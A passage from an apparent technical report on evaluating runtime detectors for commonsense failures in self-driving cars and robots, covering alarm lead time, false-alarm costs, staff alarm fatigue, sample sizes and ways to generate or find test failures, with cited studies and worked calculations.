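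Those calibration trips are hard to choose when the detector is meant to catch commonsense failures. Robot researchers usually call a run successful if the robot completed the task. A car that made it through floodwater completed its trip, so an engineer who judged by outcomes would include that trip. If the detector gave it a high score, including it could raise the threshold and make the detector less likely to flag the next car that enters a flood. To avoid this, people have to judge the decisions made during each trip as well as its outcome.

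In principle, engineers could use the same method to guarantee recall by setting the threshold from failures. They could put it just below the lowest score among the ten failures in the million windows. A new failure would then have at most a 1 in 11 chance of scoring below the threshold, so recall would be at least about 91 percent on average. This guarantee holds only if the new failure is comparable to the ten, so a threshold set from ten failures to stop for school buses would not guarantee recall for failures involving floods.

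## Whether an alarm comes in time and whether acting on it helps

An alarm that sounds as a car enters the water counts as a detection in most recall figures, but it comes too late to keep the car out. Lead time is the time between an alarm and the last moment when acting on it can still prevent harm. It is negative if the alarm comes after that moment.

### Lead time depends on the fallback

Suppose ten cars are about to drive into deep water at a steady 15 m/s, on a wet road where the brakes can slow them by 5 m/s². Two detectors each catch eight of the ten, so both have 80 percent recall. The early detector raises its alarms 60 metres before the water, and the late one 15 metres before. Stopping takes 22.5 metres once the brakes are on, plus the distance the car travels while the fallback responds.

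| Fallback | Distance needed | Lead time, early detector | Lead time, late detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic braking after 0.3 seconds | 27 m | 2.2 s | −0.8 s |
| A driver who takes over after 3 seconds | 67.5 m | −0.5 s | −3.5 s |
| Remote staff who answer after 10 seconds | 172.5 m | −7.5 s | −10.5 s |

With automatic braking, the early detector keeps eight cars out of the water. The late one keeps out none, but its alarms mean the cars enter the water at 11 metres per second instead of 15. If a driver has to take over, even the early detector's alarm comes half a second too late.

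In *Safer Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems*, Sharifi (2024) used three seconds as the minimum time a person needs to take control at 30 mph, and tested detectors that forecast a violation that far ahead. One such violation was an aircraft straying 5 metres or more from the centreline while taxiing. Each forecast is a range, and an alarm based on its pessimistic end catches more violations but is also more often false. Using the pessimistic end, the best model caught practically all the centreline violations, and more than 92 percent of its alarms were correct.

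That result probably overstates how well the model predicts new violations. In many of the simulations, the aircraft spent some time following an imaginary line more than 5 metres from the real one, and it is easy to forecast that a violation already under way will continue.

### Scores for early alarms

Robot researchers usually measure how early an alarm comes as a share of the run. If the first alarm in failed run *i* comes at step *t*ᵢ and the run lasts *T*ᵢ steps, then:

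normalised detection time = average of *t*ᵢ ÷ *T*ᵢ over failed runs

When averaging detection times, Liu and colleagues count a missed failure as 1, the same as an alarm at the end of the run. Bhardwaj and colleagues average only over the failures that the detector caught, so a detector can look fast because it misses the hard cases. In their tests, Robometer without further training had a detection time of 0.67 and caught 33 percent of the failures, while SAFE-MLP had a detection time of 0.75 and caught 77 percent. If the recall and detection times came from the same thresholds, counting misses as 1 would make SAFE-MLP the faster detector, with 0.81 against 0.89 for Robometer.

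Balanced time-weighted accuracy combines early warning with false alarms:

balanced time-weighted accuracy = ½ × (*E* + *S*)

Here *S* is the share of successful runs without an alarm. To calculate *E*, evaluators add up 1 − *t*ᵢ ÷ *T*ᵢ for the failures the detector caught and divide the sum by the total number of failed runs. Suppose a detector catches four of five failures, each halfway through the run, and raises false alarms in 10 percent of successful runs. *E* is 4 × 0.5 ÷ 5, or 0.4, and *S* is 0.9, so the score is 0.65. A detector that never raises an alarm and one that flags every run at the first step both score 0.5.

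The table shows results from Liu and colleagues. The last two columns follow from the other three.

| Detector and robot policy | Balanced accuracy | Normalised detection time | Balanced time-weighted accuracy | Failures caught | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIPER, OpenVLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.559 | 69% | 7% |
| ReAP, OpenVLA | 0.770 | 0.326 | 0.701 | 81% | 27% |
| Diff-DAgger, π₀ | 0.531 | 0.163 | 0.454 | 99% | 93% |

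Diff-DAgger, which measures how uncertain the policy is about its actions, raised the earliest alarms of any detector tested on π₀, but only because it flagged nearly every run. ReAP's time-weighted score is well above FIPER's, even though ReAP interrupted about four times as many successful runs. Whether the earlier warning justifies those interruptions depends on how much harm an interruption does, which the score does not take into account.

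Recall measured at the end of a run also doesn't show when the detector caught the failures. SAFE-MLP had caught only 8 percent of failures by halfway. SAFE-LSTM, a version that remembers earlier steps, had caught 37 percent by then and 72 percent by the end. If a robot has to be stopped in the first half of its run to save the task, SAFE-LSTM catches more than four times as many failures in time, even though its final recall is lower than SAFE-MLP's.

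None of these scores measures lead time, because they compare the alarm with the end of the run. Suppose a robot drops and breaks a cup at step 40, then keeps trying to pick up the pieces until the run times out at step 200. An alarm at step 60 has a normalised detection time of 0.3, which looks early, but it comes 20 steps after the cup broke.

### Misses in a row

The order of a system's mistakes can matter as much as their number. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) describes a car approaching a stopped car. The moving car has an object detector that detects vehicles in each camera image and a tracker that records where they were. The tracker drops the stopped car after the detector misses it nine times in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash.

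The damage done at a given miss rate depends on how the misses are spaced. Fourteen misses in 100 images would do little damage if the tracker never went nine images without a detection, but fourteen in a row would cause a crash within 1.4 seconds at ten images a second.

If the object detector missed the car in 10 percent of images and the misses were independent, the chance that it would miss the car in all of 14 particular images would be 1 in 100 trillion. But real misses tend to cluster because their causes last from one image to the next. Low sun that blinds a camera for two seconds can produce 20 misses in a row, so an engineer who multiplies the individual probabilities will greatly underestimate the risk.

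A runtime detector's misses delay an alarm more when they come in a row. If the detector checks a car's decisions ten times a second and misses a failure at every other check, its first alarm comes at most a tenth of a second late. If it misses the failure at the first 14 checks, a car at 15 metres per second travels 21 metres before the alarm. Evaluators should therefore report the longest run of misses in each failure as well as the share of moments missed.

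### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

An early alarm is useful only if the response to it improves the outcome. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, introduced three measures that compare a system with and without its detector. Evaluators first give each case a safety score and a mission score, which describes how well the system did its job. The measures are then:

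- Safety gain is the average safety score with the detector, minus the average without it.
- Residual hazard is the average safety score of a system that makes no errors, minus the average with the detector.
- Availability cost is the average mission score without the detector, minus the average with it.

The evaluators have to decide what counts as dangerous before they can calculate any of this. That makes their safety assumptions explicit, which is one advantage of the method.

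*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) used a simple version to test detectors for an aircraft landing by camera. A small neural network had to find the runway in 2,212 synthetic images. The safety gain is the share of all images in which the network was wrong and the detector rejected its answer. The residual hazard is the share in which the network was wrong and the detector accepted its answer. The availability cost is the share in which the network was right but the detector rejected its answer.

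The study combined three detectors. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the range planned for landing. The second checks image properties such as brightness and saturation against those of the training images. The third compares the network's internal values with those from correct detections. The last column shows the safety gain expected from rejecting the same number of images at random.

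| Detector | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Gain from random rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0 |
| Position and angle | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.041 |
| Image properties | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.039 |
| Internal values | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 0.021 |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 0.082 |

Together, the detectors cut the hazard almost in half, from 0.202 to 0.105. But they rejected about three correct answers for every wrong one, and random rejection at the same rate would have produced most of that reduction. Only the detector that reads internal values did much better than chance.

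Dario and colleagues also tested blurred, foggy, noisy and overly bright images. With the mildest noise, the image-property detector reduced the residual hazard from 0.319 to zero by rejecting nearly every image, including the 68 percent that the network handled correctly. The researchers consider a high rejection rate acceptable for such images because they are rare in practice. That is reasonable if a pilot can take over, but much less so if the aircraft has no other way to find the runway.

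A missed runway is a sensing error, but evaluators can use the same measures for commonsense failures. They can also use them to separate dangerous mistakes from harmless ones, as Salvi and colleagues did with a detector that learns readable rules about when a car's vision system is unreliable. The detector uses weather, road type, time of day and image quality, and its rules are "fuzzy", meaning that a condition such as poor visibility can be partly true.

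Salvi and colleagues conclude that the fuzzy detector improves safety while keeping the car available. Their results support only the second claim. For misses that could lead to hitting a stopped car, the fuzzy detector had an availability cost of 0.032 and a safety gain of zero. A neural network tested for comparison had a safety gain of 0.0048, close to the maximum possible, but an availability cost of 0.769. Even random alarms had a safety gain of 0.0015.

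Salvi and colleagues attribute the zero safety gain to having already excluded conditions in which the car's vision was unreliable, which left little room for improvement. The remaining hazard was small, at about 0.005, or roughly 11 images. But the detector caught none of them, so the test provides no evidence that it makes the car safer. The results are also inconsistent, because safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the same total for every detector tested on the same images, and they don't.

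### When a false alarm does harm

Availability cost measures false alarms as lost service. Sharifi similarly describes them as inconvenient or inefficient, and therefore less serious than missed violations. For a taxiing aircraft, a false alarm mostly means delayed flights. But a car that stops suddenly on a motorway can cause a crash, and even pulling over can do harm, as when the Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian.

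Suppose one stop in 1,000 causes harm. In the example of a million driving windows, a detector with 95 percent recall and a 1 percent false alarm rate stops the car about 10,000 times and catches 9.5 failures. Those stops cause about 10 harms, so the detector has no net benefit even if each of the 9.5 failures would have hurt someone and every stop came in time.

If *h* is the chance that a stop causes harm and *g* is the chance that a stop during a real failure prevents harm, the detector reduces the total only if:

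precision > *h* ÷ *g*

This assumes that the harms are equally serious. In the example, precision is just under 0.1 percent and *h* is 0.1 percent, so the detector falls slightly short even if *g* is 100 percent. If only one failure in five would have led to harm, precision would need to be above 0.5 percent.

Weighing misses against false alarms leads to the same answer. This detector is worth having only if a miss is more than about 1,050 times as bad as the average false alarm. If one false alarm in 1,000 is as bad as a miss, the ratio can't be more than 1,000, so the detector isn't worth having. A company that assumes a ratio of 10,000 because a false alarm only stops the car has left out the harm that stopping can do.

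A gentler fallback can change the result. If the car slows down instead of stopping, and slowing down causes harm once in every 20,000 alarms, then 10,000 alarms cause 0.5 harmful events on average. The detector is then clearly useful, provided that slowing down prevents most of the harm from real failures.

### Comparing an alarm with doing nothing

On the road, nobody can replay the same moment with and without an intervention. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, did this in a simulator. They used two robot policies: OpenVLA-OFT, a further-trained version of OpenVLA, and π₀.₅. The tasks came from LIBERO-Spatial, a set of object-handling tasks, and LIBERO-Plus, which adds disturbances such as sensor noise. The method has two parts. The first determines whether a run can still succeed:

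1. While the robot attempts a task, the program saves the complete state of the simulator and the policy every 8 or 10 steps.
2. The program restarts the run from a saved state several times, with small random changes to the arm's movements. In some restarts, the policy simply carries on. In others, the robot first follows a fixed recovery script. It freezes, lowers and releases anything it seems to be holding, pulls back, and then lets the policy continue.
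3. A state counts as recoverable if a cautious estimate puts the chance of success at 50 percent or more with at least one of the responses under study.
4. The last recoverable state in the run is its recoverability horizon. An alarm after this point comes too late for those responses.

The second part compares what is lost by stopping and restarting a run with what is lost by letting it continue. In total, the researchers recorded 1,562 runs, of which 262 failed, and made 128,340 restarts.

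On LIBERO-Plus, OpenVLA-OFT failed in 66 of 481 runs. Of the failed runs, only 14 had a recoverable state if the policy carried on, 33 had one with the recovery script, and 34 had one if either response was allowed. In the other 32, neither response was good enough at any saved point, so no alarm could have prevented the failure with the fallbacks tested.

The script did not always help. For π₀.₅ on LIBERO-Plus, 25 of 55 failures were recoverable with either response alone. In two tests with a deliberately weakened OpenVLA-OFT, the script reduced the number of recoverable failures from 50 to 43 and from 51 to 41. An unnecessary recovery can cause a robot that is doing reasonably well to lose its grip or waste time.

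Recoverability also doesn't always decline steadily. In 8 of the 20 failed runs that the researchers examined more closely, the script's chance of success fell and then clearly rose again, so acting immediately is not always best, even when the alarm is correct.

### What a stop saves and what it costs

The stop-and-reset calculation puts time and resets on one scale, where a reset counts as 1 and the time taken by a typical successful run counts as 0.1. Every failed run in the study lasted until the 220-step time limit, after which the robot had to reset anyway. A correct alarm therefore saves only the time left before the limit, while a false alarm adds a reset and another attempt.

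One of the detectors measures the time since the robot's hand last moved more than a centimetre between checks. On OpenVLA-OFT, it caught 87.9 percent of failures, at step 133 on average. Stopping there saved 87 steps, equivalent to about 0.09 resets. A false alarm used the equivalent of 1.24 resets, which is 1 for the reset plus 0.30 for completing the task from a fresh start, minus 0.06 for the time saved by cutting the first attempt short.

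Let *p* be the share of runs that fail and *d* the share of failures caught. The false alarm rate at which the detector breaks even is:

break-even rate = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × *d* × saving per catch ÷ cost per false alarm

With 13.7 percent of runs failing, this gives 0.159 × 0.879 × 0.09 ÷ 1.24, or about 1 percent. The researchers had set the threshold for a false alarm rate of 5 percent, but the rate in the test was 7.25 percent. Acting on the alarms added 0.0835 resets per completed task, or about one for every 12 tasks.

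Better detection could not have solved this, because even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would do no net good once its false alarm rate reached about 3 percent for OpenVLA-OFT or a little over 2 percent for π₀.₅.

### Good scores, no saving

The researchers tested four kinds of detector, one of them in two versions, on up to four sets of runs, for a total of 15 combinations. A combination passed a test only if its whole 95 percent confidence interval was better than the reference value.

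| Test | Combinations that passed |
|---|---|
| AUROC over the whole run | 15 of 15 |
| AUROC over an early part of the run | 9 of 15 |
| AUROC before step 100 | 11 of 15 |
| A combined score for accuracy and timing | 15 of 15 |
| Alarms at or before the recoverability horizon | 11 of 15 |
| Lower cost than random alarms at the same rate | 5 of 15 |
| Lower cost than never intervening | 0 of 15 |

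The first five rows are the detection and timing scores, which total 61 passes out of 75. They don't measure what happens after an alarm, so a detector can pass all five and still trigger too many expensive resets.

The length of the failed runs also made detection look easier than it was. Every failure lasted 220 steps and successful runs were shorter, so a detector that only counted steps had an AUROC of 1.000. When the researchers compared only an early part of the runs, the AUROC of the detector that tracks hand movement fell from 0.979 to 0.637.

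SAFE-style detectors ranked failures well, but one of them had a false alarm rate of 26.5 percent on new tasks instead of the intended 5 percent. A detector that measured disagreement among π₀.₅'s proposed actions had a false alarm rate of only 2.3 percent, yet acting on its alarms still gave slightly worse results than doing nothing. A timer that stopped every unfinished run at step 168 gave much better results than the detector that tracks hand movement, and about the same results as never intervening.

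Beating random alarms is not enough to show that a detector works, either. The researchers reversed the hand-movement detector's scores, so that it treated a lack of movement as a good sign. This useless detector still beat random alarms in all four test sets.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues warn that 61 of 75 and 0 of 15 are descriptive counts. The scores are related and the test sets overlap, so the 75 and 15 comparisons are not independent tests. These results don't establish a saving for any of the detectors, but 0 of 15 doesn't prove that every detector raised costs either, because a confidence interval that included both a small saving and a small loss also failed the test.

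### How far the result depends on the fallback

When the same alarms triggered the recovery script instead of a reset, the extra cost fell by a factor of 3 to 13. Even then, no detector produced a clear saving on the two main test sets. Thresholds chosen to minimise cost on the validation data produced no alarms in the test in five of eight cases.

Detectors did better when failures were more common. On the weakened policies, using a SAFE-style detector led to fewer resets per completed task than never intervening in three of six evaluations. The largest reduction was 0.043 resets per completed task, in a test where 34 percent of runs failed.

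For commonsense failures, the most important limit of these simulations is that letting a run fail wasted time but broke nothing. If each failure also caused damage, and every correct alarm came early enough to prevent it, the hand-movement detector would break even at damage worth about 0.6 resets per failure for OpenVLA-OFT and 1.4 for π₀.₅. A broken plate could easily cost more than that, and a car in a creek would cost far more.

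The results show that a good detection score is poor evidence of a benefit, and that engineers need to test each detector with the fallback it will trigger. The results don't show that runtime detectors are useless on the road. The study tested one fixed recovery script in simulation, with an assumed penalty for resets. A script that could find and pick up a dropped block might rescue many more runs.

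Fallbacks can also work in sequence. In the flood example, the early detector's alarm at 60 metres came too late for a driver who needs three seconds to take over. But if the car brakes gently as soon as the alarm sounds, it can slow to 5 metres per second with 20 metres left. A driver who started to respond at that point would travel 15 metres while taking over and another 2.5 metres while braking, stopping 2.5 metres short of the water. Slowing down is a mild response if the alarm is false, and it gives a person time to judge whether to stop.

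### What a person can handle

A person who checks alarms before the car stops can prevent most of the harm from false ones. Suppose the detector from the million-window example sends its alarms to remote staff, who dismiss 99 percent of the false ones. The cars then make about 100 unnecessary stops instead of 10,000, and the expected harm from those stops falls from 10 to 0.1.

The difficulty is the workload of checking alarms. The detector raises 3.6 false alarms per hour of driving, so 1,000 cars on the road produce 3,600 an hour. If each alarm takes a minute to check, 60 people have to check them without a break. Only about one alarm in 1,050 is real, so each person sees a real failure about once every 18 hours of work.

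People who deal with almost nothing but false alarms tend to respond more slowly or dismiss alarms out of habit, which is known as alarm fatigue. If the detector has 95 percent recall but staff wrongly dismiss one real alarm in five, recall for the whole service is only 76 percent. Lowering the threshold to catch more failures could backfire, because the additional false alarms might lead staff to dismiss more of the real ones.

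Alarms also come in bursts. A storm can flood many roads at once, just when the staff's help matters most. Suppose 60 people can answer 60 alarms a minute, and the number arriving triples from 60 to 180 a minute. After ten minutes, 1,200 alarms are waiting, and a new one will take 20 minutes to reach the front of the queue. That is too long for a car approaching a flood, though not for one that has already stopped somewhere safe.

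A prompt answer from staff can still be wrong, like the one that sent a waiting Waymo past a school bus in Austin. Companies can measure how often staff make such mistakes by mixing unlabeled recordings of known failures into the normal queue and counting how many the staff catch. The test should include the busiest hours, since staff who do well with ten alarms an hour may do much worse with sixty.

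## Finding enough failures to test a detector

Testing remote staff with known failures, or measuring a detector's recall, requires recordings of real failures. Commonsense failures are so rare that most test sets contain only a few, and even a perfect score on a few failures is weak evidence of reliability.

### How many failures a test needs

Suppose a detector catches 30 failures out of 30. If its true miss rate were *m*, the chance of that result would be (1 − *m*)^30, which is 5 percent when *m* is about 9.5 percent. At 95 percent confidence, the test therefore shows only that the detector misses fewer than about one failure in ten. For *n* failures and no misses, the limit is:

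highest plausible miss rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The table gives the number of failures a test needs to support a claim at 95 percent confidence.

| Claim | No misses in the test | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate below 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| Miss rate below 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| Miss rate below 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

Collecting 299 failures takes about 83,000 hours of driving if there is one failure per 100,000 ten-second windows. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day would drive that much in a little more than a week, but somebody would then have to find the failures among 30 million windows. For failures as rare as Waymo's school bus citations, roughly one per 60,000 hours, the same fleet would need almost five years, and the driving software would have changed many times by then.

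These numbers also hold only if the failures are independent. Thirty recordings of the same software passing buses at the same stop provide little more information than one.

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) notes that researchers typically compare robot policies on 20 to 30 real trials, too few to separate them with confidence. The detector tests in *FailureGen* (Santhosh, Sathe and Jhunjhunwala, 2026) were slightly larger, with 36 real failures by a two-armed robot that stacks reels. A detector trained on real recordings caught 28 of them, and one that also learned from generated videos caught 33.

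The 95 percent confidence intervals for recall overlap, at 61 to 90 percent for the first detector and 78 to 98 percent for the second. A paired comparison is fairer because both detectors were tested on the same 36 failures, but it doesn't establish that the second is better either. Even if the second detector caught every failure the first did and five more, two equally good detectors would produce a split that one-sided by chance 1 time in 16. The second detector raised no alarms in 41 failure-free runs, which is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 7 percent.

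### Errors inserted into recorded data

The easiest way to get more test cases is to take recordings with correct labels and replace some of the labels with wrong ones. Engineers then check whether the detector finds the errors. They know exactly which labels they changed, so nobody has to judge which ones are wrong. In *Explaining Errors in Autonomous Vehicles*, Gilpin (2021) gives another reason for such methods: real failure data is unavailable, and collecting it by driving into bad situations would be unethical.

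*On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) uses two recipes for wrong labels. One picks them at random. If there are *K* classes and a share *η* of the labels should be wrong, each wrong class has this probability:

probability of each wrong class = *η* ÷ (*K* − 1)

With ten classes, an error rate of 20 percent and every wrong label equally likely, a pedestrian is mislabelled as a traffic cone 2.2 percent of the time and as a bus equally often. The other method favours the mistakes that a trained classifier makes, so a van would be mislabelled as a truck more often than as a cone.

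Both recipes can make errors too easy to find. In *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, Chong, Hong and Manning (2022) compared different kinds of inserted error in tweets with part-of-speech labels. They changed 5 percent of the labels and used a language model to measure how improbable each label was. Random errors and errors based on commonly confused classes were easy to spot. Wrong labels that human annotators had chosen were much harder to distinguish from correct ones, because people tend to make mistakes where the text is ambiguous.

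Real mistakes in driving data are probably also harder to find than the scrambled labels in Gilpin's test. Chong and colleagues made their errors realistic by reusing the votes of annotators who had disagreed with the final label. For a car, engineers can reuse the mistakes its vision software made on recordings outside its training data.

Some mistakes are also hard to insert. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) points out that some error models start from the objects in a simulated scene, so they can remove or alter an object but may not produce a phantom one.

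Wrong labels mainly test a detector on perception errors. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) comes closer to commonsense failures by inserting faults into high-level driving commands. The researchers define each fault's type, trigger, duration, severity and expected hazard, and place the faults near decision points, such as the edge of a restricted zone. To simulate a failure at a flooded road, engineers could replace "stop" with "continue" as the car nears the water. But an abrupt switch from sensible commands to a foolish one may be easier to detect than a mistake that follows from the software's earlier conclusions.

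### Simulated and generated scenes

Engineers can also create dangerous scenes synthetically. They can flood a simulated road to any depth or use a generative model to produce video of events that nobody filmed.

Santhosh and colleagues start with a recorded failure and a recorded success. They insert the robot's movements from the failure into the successful run and generate the rest of the video with a world model, a neural network that predicts how a scene will look after given movements. Annotators then label what the video shows, since a movement that dropped a reel in one scene may not drop it in another. The 108 attempts produced 75 usable failures, of which 69 showed the intended mistake and 6 showed a different one.

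Those 75 videos reuse movements from only 23 real failures, so they add new surroundings but few new mistakes. They shouldn't count as 75 independent failures in the formula for the miss rate. Santhosh and colleagues used them only for training and tested on real recordings, which avoids this problem.

Testing on artificial failures can reward a detector for recognising how researchers made them. *Guardian* (2025) describes a method that automatically turns successful robot demonstrations into failures, and a detector trained on those failures. Navasardyan and colleagues tested that detector, also called Guardian, on recordings from 14 sources. On failures that Guardian's makers had created by editing real recordings, its balanced accuracy was 0.85, the best of 13 detectors. Its average over 13 of the sources was 0.63. Gemini 3 Flash, a general-purpose model from Google, beat it on every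 source except the edited recordings. Guardian may have recognised traces of the editing, or the robot and its surroundings may have been familiar from training.

Because simulation differs from reality, training a detector on simulated failures can also make it miss more real ones, and accuracy alone may not reveal this. *I-FailSense* (2025) reports that such training improved a detector's accuracy on real recordings but significantly reduced its recall.

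Most of these robot tests also leave out planning failures, which matter most here. In a planning failure, the robot intends the wrong action from the start, such as putting a metal bowl in a microwave. Navasardyan and colleagues include only execution failures, in which the robot tries to do the right thing but fails.

### Searching for failures

Even in a simulator, random tests rarely make good software fail. Adaptive stress testing searches for disturbances that cause a failure, using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn rewards. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) describes the aim as finding the most likely path to a failure. Lee and his colleagues used the method to look for near collisions between aircraft in tests of a prototype warning system.

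Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, applied the method to a commercial self-driving truck. In the simulation, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck, and the search program adds errors to the truck's estimate of where that vehicle is. The program learns from these rewards:

- At each step, it receives log *p*(*a*), where *p*(*a*) is the probability density of the error *a* that it added. Likely errors therefore earn more than unlikely ones.
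- If the run ends in a collision, it receives no penalty.
- If the run ends without a collision, it loses a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to the smallest distance between the vehicles.

The distance penalty indicates when the program is getting closer to finding a failure. The researchers also tried diffusion-based failure sampling, which trains a generative model on the most dangerous runs so far, uses the model to produce new runs, and then repeats both steps. Each method had 1,000 training runs before its test.

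| Method | Test runs | Runs ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 2,000 | 0% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | about 3% |

The program had learned to cause collisions, so the 94.6 percent is not the truck's collision rate. The random runs are more informative about that rate. None of the 2,000 runs ended in a collision, but the rate could still be as high as 0.15 percent under the assumed sensor errors. Those errors are a guess at the most an acceptable sensor would produce. For example, at 50 metres, the error in the other vehicle's measured distance has a standard deviation of 2 metres. Warner and colleagues did not test whether the same failures occur outside the simulator.

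Adaptive stress testing found many collisions, but they followed similar patterns and required less likely errors than those found by diffusion-based sampling. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) had already warned in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that the method tends to repeat the same types of failure and to find unavoidable ones. Diffusion-based sampling also finds unavoidable collisions, because avoiding four of its nine would have required the truck to brake harder than it physically could. Three hundred collisions of one type would satisfy the sample size formula without showing how a detector handles any other type.

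The truck's failures began with false position readings, so many of them would be sensing errors. To find commonsense failures, engineers should vary the world rather than the sensor readings, for example by changing the depth of the water or the moment a child steps out from behind a bus. They also need a different reward, because the distance to another vehicle doesn't help find failures involving a flood. The reward could instead use the vehicle's margin for stopping before the water.

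Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, found failures without domain-specific guidance in pedestrian scenes that other reinforcement learning methods could not solve. The method still needs a definition of failure, which is easy to specify for a collision and hard for a foolish decision.

### Weighting a test to match ordinary driving

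A test designed to produce failures gives a distorted picture of how often they happen and which kinds are common. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each case a weight:

weight = probability in ordinary driving ÷ probability in the test

Suppose that 1 percent of the standing water that cars encounter is deep and the rest is shallow. Engineers simulate 1,000 encounters, half of them with deep water.

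| | Deep water | Shallow water |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated encounters | 500 | 500 |
| Weight | 0.01 ÷ 0.5 = 0.02 | 0.99 ÷ 0.5 = 1.98 |
| Failures | 100 | 1 |
| Weighted failures | 2 | 1.98 |

The car failed in 10.1 percent of the simulated encounters, but the weighted failure rate is only 0.4 percent (3.98 per 1,000). If the detector catches 90 of the deep-water failures and misses the one in shallow water, its recall is 89 percent unweighted but 45 percent weighted (90 × 0.02 ÷ 3.98).

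If the detector had caught that one shallow-water failure, its weighted recall would have been 95 percent. A single case affects the result this much because the engineers simulated too few shallow encounters. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which estimates how often language models produce harmful text, warns that weights can become extremely large when a test rarely covers some likely kind of failure. The estimate may then be useless even if the test produced many failures.

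Some methods adjust the test as results come in. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) reports accurate estimates for failure probabilities from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. But those were numerical examples, and nobody knows exactly how often each situation occurs on the road. If 2 percent of standing water is deep instead of 1 percent, the estimated failure rate rises from 0.4 to 0.6 percent.

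Weighting the test cases cannot correct for a kind of failure that is missing from the test. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that methods for finding individual failures usually cover only a limited range of the ways a system can fail.

### Failures in field logs

Companies that test cars with safety drivers already have records of real trouble. Kuhn (2022), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems*, extracted 2,549 disengagements from six months of BMW test drives around Munich. He combined the ten-second sequences that preceded them with an equal number of ordinary ones. His best detector predicted more than 86 percent of the disengagements seven seconds ahead, with a false alarm rate below 15 percent.

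Half of these sequences end in a disengagement by design. If only one in 1,000 did, the detector's precision would be about 0.6 percent.

Kuhn also cut each sequence into overlapping samples. Each sequence gives 91 one-second samples, or about 232,000 from the disengagements alone. But the confidence limits still depend on the number of separate disengagements. Samples from one drive should also all go into either the training data or the test data, because otherwise the detector may recognise a drive from its training data.

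A disengagement is an imperfect label for a failure. Drivers often take over as a precaution, so a takeover doesn't prove that a crash would have followed, as Kuhn acknowledges. The car's own safety system triggers some disengagements, and a detector that predicts only those may add little to that system. If the car makes a foolish decision and the driver doesn't react, the log records it as ordinary driving.

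A detector trained on the moments before a takeover can also learn misleading cues. On average, the BMW cars began to brake increasingly hard about six seconds before a disengagement. A detector that learned to treat braking as a warning sign would be less likely to flag a car that drives towards a flood at a steady speed.

### Near misses as stand-ins

Including near misses can considerably enlarge a test set. The 300 runs from diffusion-based sampling contained nine collisions and ten near misses, defined as runs in which the time to collision fell below 1.5 seconds without a crash. Counting both raises the number of cases from nine to 19.

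When a commonsense failure causes a near miss, evaluators can count the near miss as an actual failure rather than a proxy for one. The problem arises when they treat every near miss as a commonsense failure and everything else as ordinary driving. Suppose people have judged the decisions in 100,000 encounters.

| | Close call | Not close |
|---|---|---|
| Foolish decision | 60 | 240 |
| Sensible decision | 40 | 99,660 |

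The 40 sensible decisions include braking well when someone ran out in front of the car. The 240 foolish decisions that endangered nobody include masked errors. We test two detectors, one that raises an alarm at every close call and one that raises an alarm at every foolish decision.

| Detector | Labels based on closeness | Labels based on judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm at every close call | 100% recall, 100% precision | 20% recall, 60% precision |
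| Alarm at every foolish decision | 60% recall, 20% precision | 100% recall, 100% precision |

Labels based on closeness count masked errors as ordinary driving. With these labels, the useless detector gets a perfect score, and the perfect detector appears to raise four false alarms for every correct one. A detector trained on them would learn to measure distance.

Near misses are sound stand-ins for failures under these conditions:

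- They come from the failure mode that the detector is meant to catch.
- People have judged the decision without seeing how the episode ended, and have removed cases in which the system behaved sensibly.
- The test also contains foolish decisions that endangered nobody and sensible decisions that ended in a close call.
- The detector does about as well on the near misses as on whatever harmful failures are available.

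Near misses by human drivers are a weaker substitute. *Enhancing Robot Safety via MLLM-Based Semantic Interpretation of Failure Data* (Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal, 2025) used dashcam videos of collisions and near misses because no large public collection of autonomous vehicle failures existed. A language model sorted the causes into groups, attributing 35 percent to following too closely and 25 percent to failures to give way at junctions. None of the named groups concerned flooded roads. Such videos can help test whether a detector predicts common collisions, but not whether it would detect the failure when a car stops for a school bus and then drives past it.

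### Labelling the cases

Labels based on judgement need several judges, because one person's idea of common sense may be unusual. An odd number prevents ties. Chong and colleagues had five people check each suspect label in a set of film reviews, and required three votes to confirm it. They classed a label as correctable if three people agreed on the same replacement, and as "non-agreement" if no answer had three votes.

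Evaluators should report how often the judges agree, but the raw percentage is misleading when failures are rare. Suppose two judges each mark 10 failures in 1,000 clips and never choose the same clip. They still agree on 98 percent of clips, because both leave 980 unmarked. The kappa statistic corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

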